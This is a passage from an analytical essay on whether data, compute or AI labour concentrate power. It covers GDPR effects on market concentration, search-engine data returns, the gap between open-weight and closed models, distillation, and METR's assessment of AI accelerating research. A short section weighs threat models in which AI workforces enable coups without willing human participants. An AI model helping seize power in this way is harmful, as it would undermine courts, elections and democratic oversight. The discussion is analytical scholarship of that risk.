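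Finding such methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. So a company can train its models with fewer operations than outsiders expected and still depend on an enormous supply of chips. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the case for counting the operations in a single training run more than the case that compute brings power.

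### How much of this has happened

Coups by AI workforces and countries that outgrow the rest of the world are still hypothetical. Hadshar concedes that mature democracies almost never have coups, but she argues that coups have so far needed many willing people, and that AI could remove that protection. Her argument is reasonable, but it also means that the claim can't be tested directly against the historical record.

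There is now evidence that AI speeds up AI research, which is one step in the argument. It comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, records of staff and compute, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

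The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the finding harder to check. They also suggest that Anthropic thinks rivals could use its methods, and it protects those methods as other firms protect data.

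Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares the finding with the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

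AI assistance and compute are difficult to separate, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × R^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and R is the compute available for experiments. Doubling the labour alone raises the pace by about 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. A company whose AI makes its researchers more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Both explanations fit the view that power comes from AI labour and compute, but they differ on how much a restriction on chips would slow a leading developer.

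None of this evidence shows that one developer will keep a lasting lead. Anthropic's advantage grows only if its rivals speed up less. Faster research also does not show that a company can escape courts, elections or its own customers.

### Data about people

Another objection is that surveillance and persuasion need data about people. A government cannot find its opponents without some record of what they do, and Harari's and Pistor's fears depend on detailed knowledge of individuals. Hadshar's example of tailored lobbying suggests that even a route to power based on AI labour would use personal data.

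On this view, persuasion may need only a small amount of data. The US Congress has 535 voting members, whose votes, speeches and campaign donors are largely public, so breaking up large stores of private records would do little to protect them from tailored lobbying. An AI system could also learn about people by talking to them. A company whose assistant has millions of users gets this data because it already has those users, so its power comes first from distribution. It is also unclear how much personal detail helps persuasion. Hadshar notes that people's defences against manipulation may already be good, and that AI may not improve much on human persuaders.

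This reply is weaker for surveillance. A ruler who wants to find unknown critics needs records on everybody, and no amount of AI labour can recover a meeting that nobody recorded. But records alone have rarely been enough, because someone has to read them. Mayer-Schönberger reports that companies never use most of the data they collect, which suggests the same limit. A large AI workforce could read all these records, which would make them more dangerous even if no one collected anything new. Data and AI labour would then increase each other's effect. A law that kept records apart or had them deleted would reduce what the workforce could find out, although it could still run an army or write propaganda.

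## The view that limits on data can strengthen the largest holders

A law that limits the use of data can strengthen the largest holders. If complying costs small firms more in proportion to their size, some may give up, leaving large firms with a bigger share of the data still collected. Most of the evidence for this view comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. The GDPR requires firms to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using data about an identifiable person. It also imposes purpose limitation and requires firms to use no more personal data than they need. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

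### The cost of complying

Some compliance costs are much the same for firms of any size. A firm has to keep records of how it uses personal data, for example, and needs a system that can find and delete a customer's details on request. If this costs €200,000 a year, it takes 20% of the revenue of a firm that earns €1 million, but 0.002% of the revenue of a firm that earns €10 billion.

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) examines the costs of complying with the GDPR using the accounts of about 277,000 companies outside the EU, which must also comply if they serve EU residents. After 2018, profits fell by 2.1% at technology firms with more exposure to European consumers, while their sales did not change. One-off expenses rose but operating expenses did not, which is consistent with firms paying to set up new systems. The effect on profits was no longer statistically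 significant from 2019.

Frey and Presidente found that smaller firms lost more when they measured size by employees or assets, but not when they measured it by sales. They urge caution about this result because their database contains too few small firms. An earlier version of the study, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), reported an 8% fall in profits across all the firms in its sample, but the published version found no significant overall effect.

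*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence on firm size. It uses a large cloud-computing provider's records to compare firms that operated only within the EU with similar American firms. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the American ones. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data, with a rise of about 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth. These costs grow with the amount of data a firm uses, so small firms were at a disadvantage even apart from the fixed costs.

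Firms' total production costs rose much less, by 0.1% to 0.6% depending on the industry, because data accounts for little of what most firms spend. University of Colorado Boulder's *how privacy rules meant protect consumers may hurt small businesses* (2025), a summary of a research review, mentions an analysis in which compliance "raised costs by more than 20%", but Demirer and colleagues' figure of that size applies only to the cost of data. A cost increase of less than 1% seems too small to reshape most industries, although it could matter more to a firm whose main business is data. Demirer and colleagues left out multinational companies, so their results don't directly cover Google or Meta.

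### Why a well-known firm gets consent more easily

A firm that already meets many of a person's needs has an advantage when the law requires consent. *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) compares a general website with a specialist site that covers fewer subjects but covers them better. In the model, giving consent takes the reader some time and trouble, but only once for each firm, however much they use it.

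Suppose the general site offers quality 1 on every subject, and the specialist offers quality 1.5 on 30% of subjects. Adding the specialist is then worth

0.3 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.15

to the reader. If d is 0.2, the reader will consent to the general site but not to the specialist. The specialist can keep the reader by not using personal data, but its advertising then earns less. If all of a reader's attention is worth 10 with targeted advertising and 5 without, the specialist earns 1.5 instead of 3.

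If entering the market costs 2, the specialist would enter without the law but stays out with it. The general site's income then rises from 7 to 10, and readers lose the better coverage. Campbell and colleagues find that the problem is worst where firms can't adjust their prices, as on free websites funded by advertising.

The general site benefits because it has to ask for consent only once. If the law required separate consent each time a firm used one service's data in another, a firm with many services would have to ask more often than a specialist.

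### Using data inside one firm

A firm with many services can also obtain data internally that smaller firms have to get from one another. Suppose a newspaper's website hires one vendor to sell advertising, another to count readers and a third to host videos. Each vendor receives data about the newspaper's readers. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) explains that under the GDPR the website may share responsibility for its vendors' violations, and that a reader can sue the website over them. The newspaper can reduce this risk by using fewer vendors and choosing ones with large legal departments, such as Google, which offers all three services.

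Technical limits on tracking can have a similar effect. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) describes the concern over Google's plan to block third-party cookies in its Chrome browser. These small files let a company recognise the same browser on different websites, and rival advertising companies depended on them. Google could still have learned about people from its own search engine and video site, so a change it presented as good for privacy might have hurt its rivals more than Google. It later dropped the plan.

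The GDPR's purpose limitation applies when Google moves records from one of its services to another, just as it does when a newspaper sends records to a vendor. But outsiders can't see data move between Google's own databases, though they can see a website contact another company's server. Some of the large firm's advantage may therefore come from uneven enforcement rather than the law itself.

### What happened to websites' suppliers

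The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Three vendors with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the smallest vendor then loses half its use and the other two lose none, total use falls by 10% and the shares become about 55.6%, 33.3% and 11.1%. The index rises to about 4,321, although neither larger vendor has gained a customer. If all three had lost the same proportion of their use, the index would have stayed at 3,800.

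In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) found a similar pattern when the GDPR took effect. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors' servers each site contacted. They counted each link between a website and a vendor as one unit of use. A week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%, and the index had risen by 17%, from 146 to 171. Both index values are low because the calculation treats all types of vendor as one market.

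| Change since before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | 0% |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | +1% |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Google's share of all links rose from 28.8% to 31.9% in the first week, and Facebook's rose from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without these two companies, the index would have fallen by 6.2%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. But the proportion of sites that used Google Analytics, Google's tool for measuring audiences, fell from 78.3% to 72.0%.

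The data itself also became more concentrated. Among links that probably involved personal data, the index rose by 19.3%, compared with 5.6% among other links. In the short term, the law seems to have reduced the amount of personal data that websites passed to vendors while increasing the largest vendors' share of it.

Concentration rose by about the same amount on websites with consent tools (19.8%) as on those without them (16.5%), so consent did not cause the increase. Another team surveyed 1,000 popular European sites in August 2018 and found none that listed its vendors on the first consent screen. Users could therefore hardly have favoured the vendors they knew, and the websites chose which vendors to use. This leaves largely untested the argument by Campbell and colleagues, which assumes that users know which firm is asking for consent.

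By the end of 2018 the overall effects had faded, but the effects in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, had not. Websites may have found ways to comply without dropping vendors, or they may have relaxed when they weren't penalized. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year before the law, so even once it returned to its old level, it may still have been lower than it would have been without the law. The GDPR affected websites almost everywhere, so Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group for the later months and put more weight on the first week.

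The study also had no data on prices, so it shows that the largest vendors' shares rose for a time, but not that their market power did. A website that had cut back to Google alone might have paid more for worse service, or it might have stopped paying for vendors it didn't need.

### Studies that agree and disagree

Peukert and colleagues found a similar result when they followed more than 110,000 websites, including many less popular ones, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Less popular websites reduced their use of vendors more than popular ones did. The use of third-party cookies fell and stayed lower until the study ended, so not every kind of tracking showed the fading effect that Johnson and colleagues observed.

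*Data rule hanging over platform competition* (Yang and Liu, 2025) found the opposite in social media. It compared the EU with estimates of what would have happened there without the GDPR, and concluded that the law significantly reduced concentration between 2015 and 2020, with a stronger effect on large companies. After 2020 the effect was very weak. The EU had not yet adopted the law in 2015, so the result depends on companies or users having responded to it in advance, which is hard to distinguish from other changes in the market.

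Both findings could still be right, because the markets differ. A social network collects data directly from its own users, so the GDPR may restrict the biggest network most. Advertising vendors get their data through other companies' websites, and those websites can respond to the law by dropping the smaller vendors.

A study of phone apps, *Before and after GDPR* (2021), found no large effect on how third-party tracking was distributed across apps in Google's UK app store, where the tracking market already appeared highly concentrated. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the law had modestly improved privacy but also reduced start-up activity and increased concentration. On balance, the studies support the view that a general privacy law can help the largest firms, especially where firms depend on data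 from one another. They offer much weaker evidence that the effect is large, permanent or the same in every market.

### Control without holding the data

A company can comply with strict limits on data collection and still decide how people's data is used. In on-device processing, a phone or computer analyses its owner's data without sending it to a company. Federated learning uses the same idea to train an AI model. A company sends copies of the model to many phones, and each phone adjusts its copy using the data stored on it. The phones send back only the adjustments, which the company combines into a new model.

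In the simplest version, the company takes an average in which phones with more data count for more. If one phone with 300 examples sets a value in the model to 0.2, and another with 100 examples sets it to 0.6, the new value is

(300 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.3

The company has then learned from 400 examples without holding any of them. It also decides what the model is for, which phones take part and who may use the result. This can still be data concentration as defined earlier, because one company controls access to what can be learned from the data, even though nobody has built up a central store of it.

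In 2020, Apple and Google used on-device processing in a system that warned people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Each phone sent out random codes by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and stored the codes it received from nearby phones. People who tested positive could choose to publish their own codes. Other phones downloaded these and compared them with those they had stored, so there was no central record of who had met whom. Techdirt's *The Case For Contact Tracing Apps* argued that this was the right design for companies that operate under nearly every kind of government, since the authorities could not force someone who received a warning to do anything.

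Some governments wanted a central database so that health officials could study how the virus was spreading. Their apps needed to use Bluetooth while the phone was locked or being used for something else. Apple restricted this on iPhones, except for apps that used the system it had built with Google. France asked Apple to lift the restriction but failed to persuade it, and launched a centralised app anyway. Britain tested one on the Isle of Wight but abandoned it in June 2020, after finding that it detected only about 4% of iPhones.

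Michael Veale, a law lecturer at University College London, helped design DP-3T, the decentralised protocol on which Apple and Google based their system, as Lynskey and Veale note in their *Supplementary Written Evidence* to the UK Parliament. In the *Guardian* in July 2020, he objected to two companies having the power to decide what billions of phones could compute, though not to keeping the data on people's phones. He argued that the idea that data is power fits a supermarket with a loyalty scheme better than a company that controls the devices and software everyone else relies on. Such a company can learn about the world and change it while truthfully saying that it has never seen anyone's personal data. Veale wanted the law to spread out control over the devices themselves.

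This power was real but limited. Elected governments could not overrule Apple's decision in time to use the apps they wanted. A stricter privacy law would not have helped them, because Apple held no contact records to restrict. But the companies could not make anyone install an app, and people who distrusted their government had good reason to be glad that Apple refused. The same control over phones would have caused much more alarm if Apple had used it to help a government track its citizens.

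### Limits that apply only to dominant firms

The evidence that privacy law can increase concentration is not a sufficient reason to abandon the law. A patient benefits when a clinic can't sell her medical history, even if the law that prevents the sale also increases Google's market share. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that studies of firms' costs miss benefits to privacy because company accounts don't measure them. It adds that nobody lobbies for these unrecorded benefits, although firms lobby against the costs in their accounts.

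Lower concentration can even be worse for privacy. *Measuring third party tracker power across web and mobile* (2018) gives the example of a new tracking company that websites add to the ones they already use. The market becomes less concentrated, but one more company tracks the sites' visitors. If two trackers merge, concentration rises, but fewer companies track people. Someone who mainly wants as few companies as possible to see their browsing might prefer the merger, while someone who fears that one company will know too much might not.

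A legislature can also avoid much of the harm to small firms by limiting only the dominant ones. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* suggests specific rules for dominant firms that make browsers and mobile operating systems. These products are supposed to serve their users, but their makers may have other businesses that profit from tracking those users.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, took this approach to Facebook (now Meta). People in Germany could use Facebook only if they let the company combine their Facebook data with data from its other services, such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and from the many outside websites and apps that contained its tools. In February 2019 the authority prohibited Facebook from combining the data without users' voluntary consent. It estimated that Facebook had more than 95% of Germany's daily social network users,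 and argued that people did not freely accept the terms if their only alternative was not using Facebook. The authority treated the terms as an abuse of market power, so the decision put no new burden on Facebook's smaller rivals.

Meta challenged the decision, and a German court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may consider whether a dominant firm has broken the GDPR, provided it cooperates with the data protection authorities. Users of a dominant service can still give valid consent, but they must be able to refuse particular uses of their data without losing the service. The firm may offer them an equivalent version instead, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The Bundeskartellamt closed the case in October 2024, more than five years after its original decision, when Meta had let users keep its services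 separate and had withdrawn its appeal.

The EU turned the idea into a general rule in Article 5(2) of its Digital Markets Act. The Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that run very large platforms on which other businesses depend to reach their customers. A company normally qualifies if it has a market value of at least €75 billion, or annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion for three years, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Since March 2024, the first gatekeepers have needed a user's consent to do any of the following:

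- use personal data from other companies' services for advertising, when those services rely on the gatekeeper's platform
- combine personal data from a platform with data from the gatekeeper's other services or from other companies
- use personal data from a platform in a separate service of its own, or the reverse
- sign people in to its other services in order to combine their data.

A gatekeeper can't avoid asking for permission by claiming that it needs the data to fulfil a contract or has a legitimate business interest in it. If someone refuses, the gatekeeper may not ask them again for the same purpose within a year. The rule targets the advantage of using data internally, and a gatekeeper with many services has to ask for more permissions than a company with one. In Campbell and colleagues' model, the general website benefits because one request covers everything, and the rule changes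 that condition.

The weak point of Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act is that users can consent to having their data combined. In November 2023 Meta began requiring European users of Facebook and Instagram either to pay a monthly fee or to let it use their combined data for advertising. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for breaking Article 5(2), because it had not offered an equivalent service that used less personal data. In December 2025 the Commission said that Meta would offer a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. Many people may still agree to the full use of their data, out of habit or because they like the result.

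Even when a user refuses consent, a gatekeeper keeps much of its position. Article 5(2) doesn't give rivals any data, whereas a separate duty in the Act requires dominant search engines to share some of theirs. Facebook can still learn from everything people do on Facebook, and Apple can still decide which apps may use Bluetooth in the background.

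## Does more data give a lasting lead?

The first disagreement among the views above is over whether more data keeps a firm ahead of its rivals, as the data feedback loop theory predicts. The answer also affects how much harm limits on data can do, because a dominant firm benefits from a larger share of the remaining data only if data improves its product. The best evidence comes from search engines.

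### Why people use Google

Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much better results, default settings and data each contribute to this share. In March and April 2024, they recruited American desktop and laptop users through Prolific, an online survey panel. Of the 2,354 people who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, 1,461 met all the study's conditions and stayed until it ended two months later. About 96% of participants used Google for most of their searches, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to four groups.

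| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Showed people how to change their bookmarks | 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and showed them how to set it | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | Offered people $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Default Change | Offered people $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

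Asking people to choose a search engine changed very little, so not many of them were using Google just because switching was a nuisance. Trying Bing had a much larger effect. In the Switch Bonus group, a third of those who switched to Bing for $10 kept it when the researchers asked them to choose again two weeks later, and 66% of those surveyed after staying with Bing said it was better than they had expected. An even larger share of the Default Change group kept Bing, but 42% of them said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort.

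An offer of $1 brought Bing's share to 31% during the two weeks, while $25 brought it only to 74%. Many people are close to indifferent between Bing and Google, but some would need a large payment to switch.

Some people were paid to use Bing, and for some of them the extension reversed the order of the unpaid results on each page without telling them. Their rate of clicking the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points, and they rated Bing lower. Yet after the payments ended, Bing's share was only 3.4 points lower among them than among people who had seen the normal order. That difference was not statistically significant, although the true effect could be as large as 9 points. Data can win users for a search engine only by making it better, so if users respond only weakly to quality, that limits how many users data can win.

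Allcott and colleagues used these results to build a model of desktop search in the United States, where Bing has about 11% of the combined Bing and Google market. If everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both products were, Bing's share would rise to 24%, so most people would still choose Google. A screen that asked Chrome users to pick a search engine would add only 1.3 points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but the average user would be worse off by an estimated $73 a year, because many people who prefer Google would never switch back. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would add 15 points with almost no loss to users.

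### What Google's data would be worth to Bing

Allcott and colleagues used Bing's records to measure the value of data. They took 43,991 search terms that nobody had entered on Bing in the previous year and followed every search for them over the next year, about 12 million in all. If user data improves Bing's results, people should click the top result more often as searches for a term accumulate.

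But other things change over the same period. The first people to search for a news event may want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date. The researchers therefore counted a change in clicks only when Bing's top result also changed.

The results fit a logarithmic learning curve very closely:

quality = a + b ln(data)

Quality here is the percentage of searches in which the user clicks the top result, ln is the natural logarithm, and b shows how much data matters. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 4.28 times as much data, which would put Bing roughly level with Google, would raise this percentage from 23.5% to 24.8%, or by 1.29 points before rounding. So

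b = 1.29 / ln(4.28) ≈ 0.89

and one doubling of the data adds 0.89 × ln(2), or about 0.6 points. It adds the same 0.6 points whether Bing goes from one million records to two million or from one billion to two billion. Each further point takes about three times as much data as the search engine had before.

The curve partly supports Google's long-standing argument that its size matters little because the returns to data diminish quickly. Diminishing returns keep Google's lead from data small, but the lead lasts as long as both companies' data grows at the same rate. If Google has 4.28 times as much data as Bing, its lead is b × ln(4.28), or 1.29 points, however much data the two have in total. When both double their data, both improve by 0.6 points and the gap stays the same. Bing could close the gap only by growing its data at a faster rate than Google or by getting some of Google's.

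The damage from reversing the results was about twelve times as large as the lead, yet it drove few users away from Bing. In the model, giving Bing all of Google's records of searches and clicks leaves Google's share at 88.9%. Even if everyone were attentive and well informed, sharing the data would lower Google's share only from 75.7% to 75.6%. If users responded to quality as strongly as the experiment allows, the share would fall from 75.3% to 74.8%.

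This is partly because, in the model, people who have never tried Bing do not learn that it has improved, so the improvement cannot attract them. In reality, they might hear about it from friends or read a review. But Google might respond to the loss of its advantage by improving its own product, which would make the effect on its share even smaller.

Allcott and colleagues describe their estimate of the returns to data as the most speculative part of the study. They assume that data improves clicks on a search term only by changing the ranking, and they extend a pattern found in new search terms to popular ones. The gain would be larger if Google's data advantage is more than 4.28 times. Google's share of American desktop searches is about eight times Bing's, and an eightfold advantage in data, or three doublings, would be worth a little under 2 points. The experiment covers only desktop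 computers, and switching may be harder on phones. Its participants were also younger and better educated than American adults in general.

Both companies also have links to the researchers. Microsoft, which owns Bing, supplied the search records, and three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research. A fourth has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. The results don't consistently favour either company. Google would welcome the finding that sharing its data would have little effect, but not the finding that default settings inflate its market share.

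### Other experiments with search data

Earlier estimates of the learning curve are similar. Allcott and colleagues report that Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found that increasing the searches for a term from 1 to 5,000 raised the click-through rate by 3 to 5 points. The curve from Bing's records predicts 6.1 points for the same increase, so it does not seem to understate the value of data. However, it counts searches for a term regardless of who made them, so it leaves out what a search engine learns from an individual's own history, which Schaefer and Sapi also examined.

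Klein and colleagues (2022) are more favourable to sharing. According to *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026), they showed that competing products can improve only if large search engines share user data. This finding concerns the quality of results, so it can be correct even if few people would switch to the improved products.

Lei and colleagues studied what happens when a smaller company loses a leader's data. They worked with a Chinese technology company whose mobile app suggests search terms as people type. The company normally combined its own suggestions with those from a leading search engine, which it obtained through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software request information from another's. For 108 days, the company removed the search engine's suggestions for some users, chosen at random from a group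 of more than 2.3 million, and kept everything else the same.

People without the leader's suggestions clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. Lei and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in these clicks leads to a 1.85% fall in clicks on the top search result, so losing the leader's data would have reduced clicks on the top result by a little under 1%. The loss was greater among people who searched a lot.

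The effect shrank over time. Clicks on suggestions were 8.1% to 9% lower in the first three weeks, but 3.6% to 4.5% lower in the last weeks. The improvement was greatest for search terms on which the company had collected more of its own data, which suggests that it was learning to do without the leader. A company that keeps using a leader's suggestions may learn less from its own users and remain dependent. In a second experiment, the company kept the leader's suggestions but ranked them lower, which may let it benefit from them while still learning from its own users.

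This is the best evidence that a data advantage can wear off, but conditions favoured the company. The app's search suggestions had about 100 million users a month, so the company could gather its own data quickly. A start-up with 10,000 users might take years to do the same. The company also lost access to finished suggestions, which contain the leader's analysis as well as its data. After 16 weeks, the gap had only halved.

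### Two accounts of data in the AI market

The evidence from search concerns records of behaviour, whereas language models learn mainly from text. Anyone can copy much of that text, so a lead in data may be harder to keep. Abbott and Marar (2025) argue this in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours free markets. They say a newcomer can collect public web pages, use open datasets, buy licences or generate synthetic data. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals in September 2023, but 16 developers had produced better models by November 2024.

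They also argue that having suitable data matters more than having a lot of data. A facial recognition system for a diverse American city would do better with 100,000 faces of both sexes and several races than with a million faces of one sex or race. And unlike a social network, a chatbot does not become more useful to someone just because their friends use it.

Their figures on market share are more ambiguous. In January 2025, ChatGPT had 59.5% of AI chatbot use and Google's Gemini only 13.5%, although Google had far more data from its other services, so the company with the most data did not automatically win. But Microsoft's Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's models, had another 14.3%, which gave products based on those models almost three-quarters of the market. A newcomer that far ahead in users can begin to build its own data advantage.

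*Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Marty is an economist at the French national research organisation CNRS and Université Côte d'Azur, and a former board member of the French competition authority. Warin is a professor at HEC Montréal. They published the paper through CIRANO, a Quebec research centre that receives money from the provincial government and from its member organisations, which include companies.

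Marty and Warin argue that control of high-quality data and computing power matters more than talent or clever model designs. Training a leading model is very expensive, but supplying it to one more customer costs little, so the market favours a few large firms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model after using less computing power than the leaders. Marty and Warin accept that this showed better engineering can reduce the advantage of having more data and computing power, but they do not think it removes that advantage. A rival without the leaders' data could still offer a product, but customers might find it worse. Marty and Warin also point out that large companies often partner with the start-ups that might have displaced them.

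Marty and Warin disagree with Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, about whether rivals can find good enough substitutes for the data that the leaders keep to themselves. Both sides agree that leading models require large investments in computing, but Abbott says that a high cost doesn't necessarily keep rivals out for good. Marty and Warin treat data and computing power together, so the high training cost they describe would remain even if every developer had the same data. They say that ten times more data or computing can bring "disproportionate" improvements, but they don't measure the effect of data alone. In search, ten times more data would add only about 2 points to Bing's click-through rate.

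### The gap between open and closed models

Abbott's main evidence is how quickly rivals catch up. He cites a Stanford University report in which the gap between the best closed and open-weight models on some tests fell from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers. Abbott argues that if exclusive data were decisive, the gap should have grown or at least stayed the same.

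More recent figures show a short but persistent gap between closed and open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

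Raschka also worked out how far behind several well-known open models were when their developers released them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. If the leaders' advantage helped them get further ahead, one would expect these gaps to widen steadily. They have not, but the open models have not overtaken the closed ones either.

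Openness is also a poor proxy for a lack of data. Meta and Amazon both hold enormous amounts of data on their customers' behavior. On 3 December Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, almost three months further back than Moonshot's model, although Amazon surely has more data about consumers. This suggests that shopping records do little to improve the abilities the index measures. However, Amazon may have aimed for a cheaper model, so the comparison is weak evidence.

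The length of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI, using its own index, estimates an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may do better on public tests because their training data contains similar questions. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Three months is therefore probably closer to the low end of the plausible range than to the middle.

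A short lead can also persist. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Customers who need the best model will pay for it even if a free one will soon match it. For a task that both can do, such as sorting invoices, the same customers may choose the cheaper model.

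A gap in test scores also does not measure market power. In *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, Thomas (2026) considers revenue, downloads, web traffic and the amount of text that models process, and concludes that the available data cannot give complete market shares. For example, a company can download an open model once and use it privately a million times without any outsider knowing.

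### How much distillation explains

The gap may be short partly because rivals learn from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and compiled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B model. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

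Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. It can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need advanced chips. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

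The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, offers Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the American explanation, because Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Raschka's figures fit this argument. The model Moonshot released before the defences were strengthened was 95 days behind at release, and its successor, released afterwards, was 64 days behind. But two releases are too few to show a trend, and the gap at release depends on when the leaders publish. Moonshot could also have used answers collected earlier, or found ways round the defences. Moonshot says that K3's progress came from its own innovations in model design, but it has an interest in saying so.

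The two explanations have different consequences for a lead in data. If followers depend on distillation, a leader that sells access to its model also gives away part of what the model learned from its data, including data that nobody else holds. Its lead is short because it has to sell its product, and it could stay ahead longer by restricting access or keeping its best models to itself. The followers could stay close but would find it hard to get ahead. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. If followers progress mainly through their own methods and public text, restricting access would make much less difference.

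American companies also learn from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. This is different from distilling a model, but it still makes a lead harder for either country's companies to keep.

### Records of how people use AI

Records of how people use an AI model could give a developer a longer-lasting lead than public text can. When someone asks an AI agent to repair a program, the agent's developer may be able to see the request, each step the agent took, the error messages it received and whether the person accepted the repair. No other company has that record, and it shows which approach worked, which a page of text often doesn't.

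Distillation does not provide these records, because a rival that pays for access to a model sees only the answers to its own questions, not what other customers asked or whether they were satisfied. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) therefore suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by using reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. This would be a data feedback loop like the one in search, but for much more complicated work.

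There are also reasons to expect a small effect. Practice on problems with checkable answers can replace some of these records, and Kaplan attributes recent progress mainly to algorithms. Users also judge some work poorly, since they may accept a repair that fails a month later. Many business customers will not let a developer train on their files.

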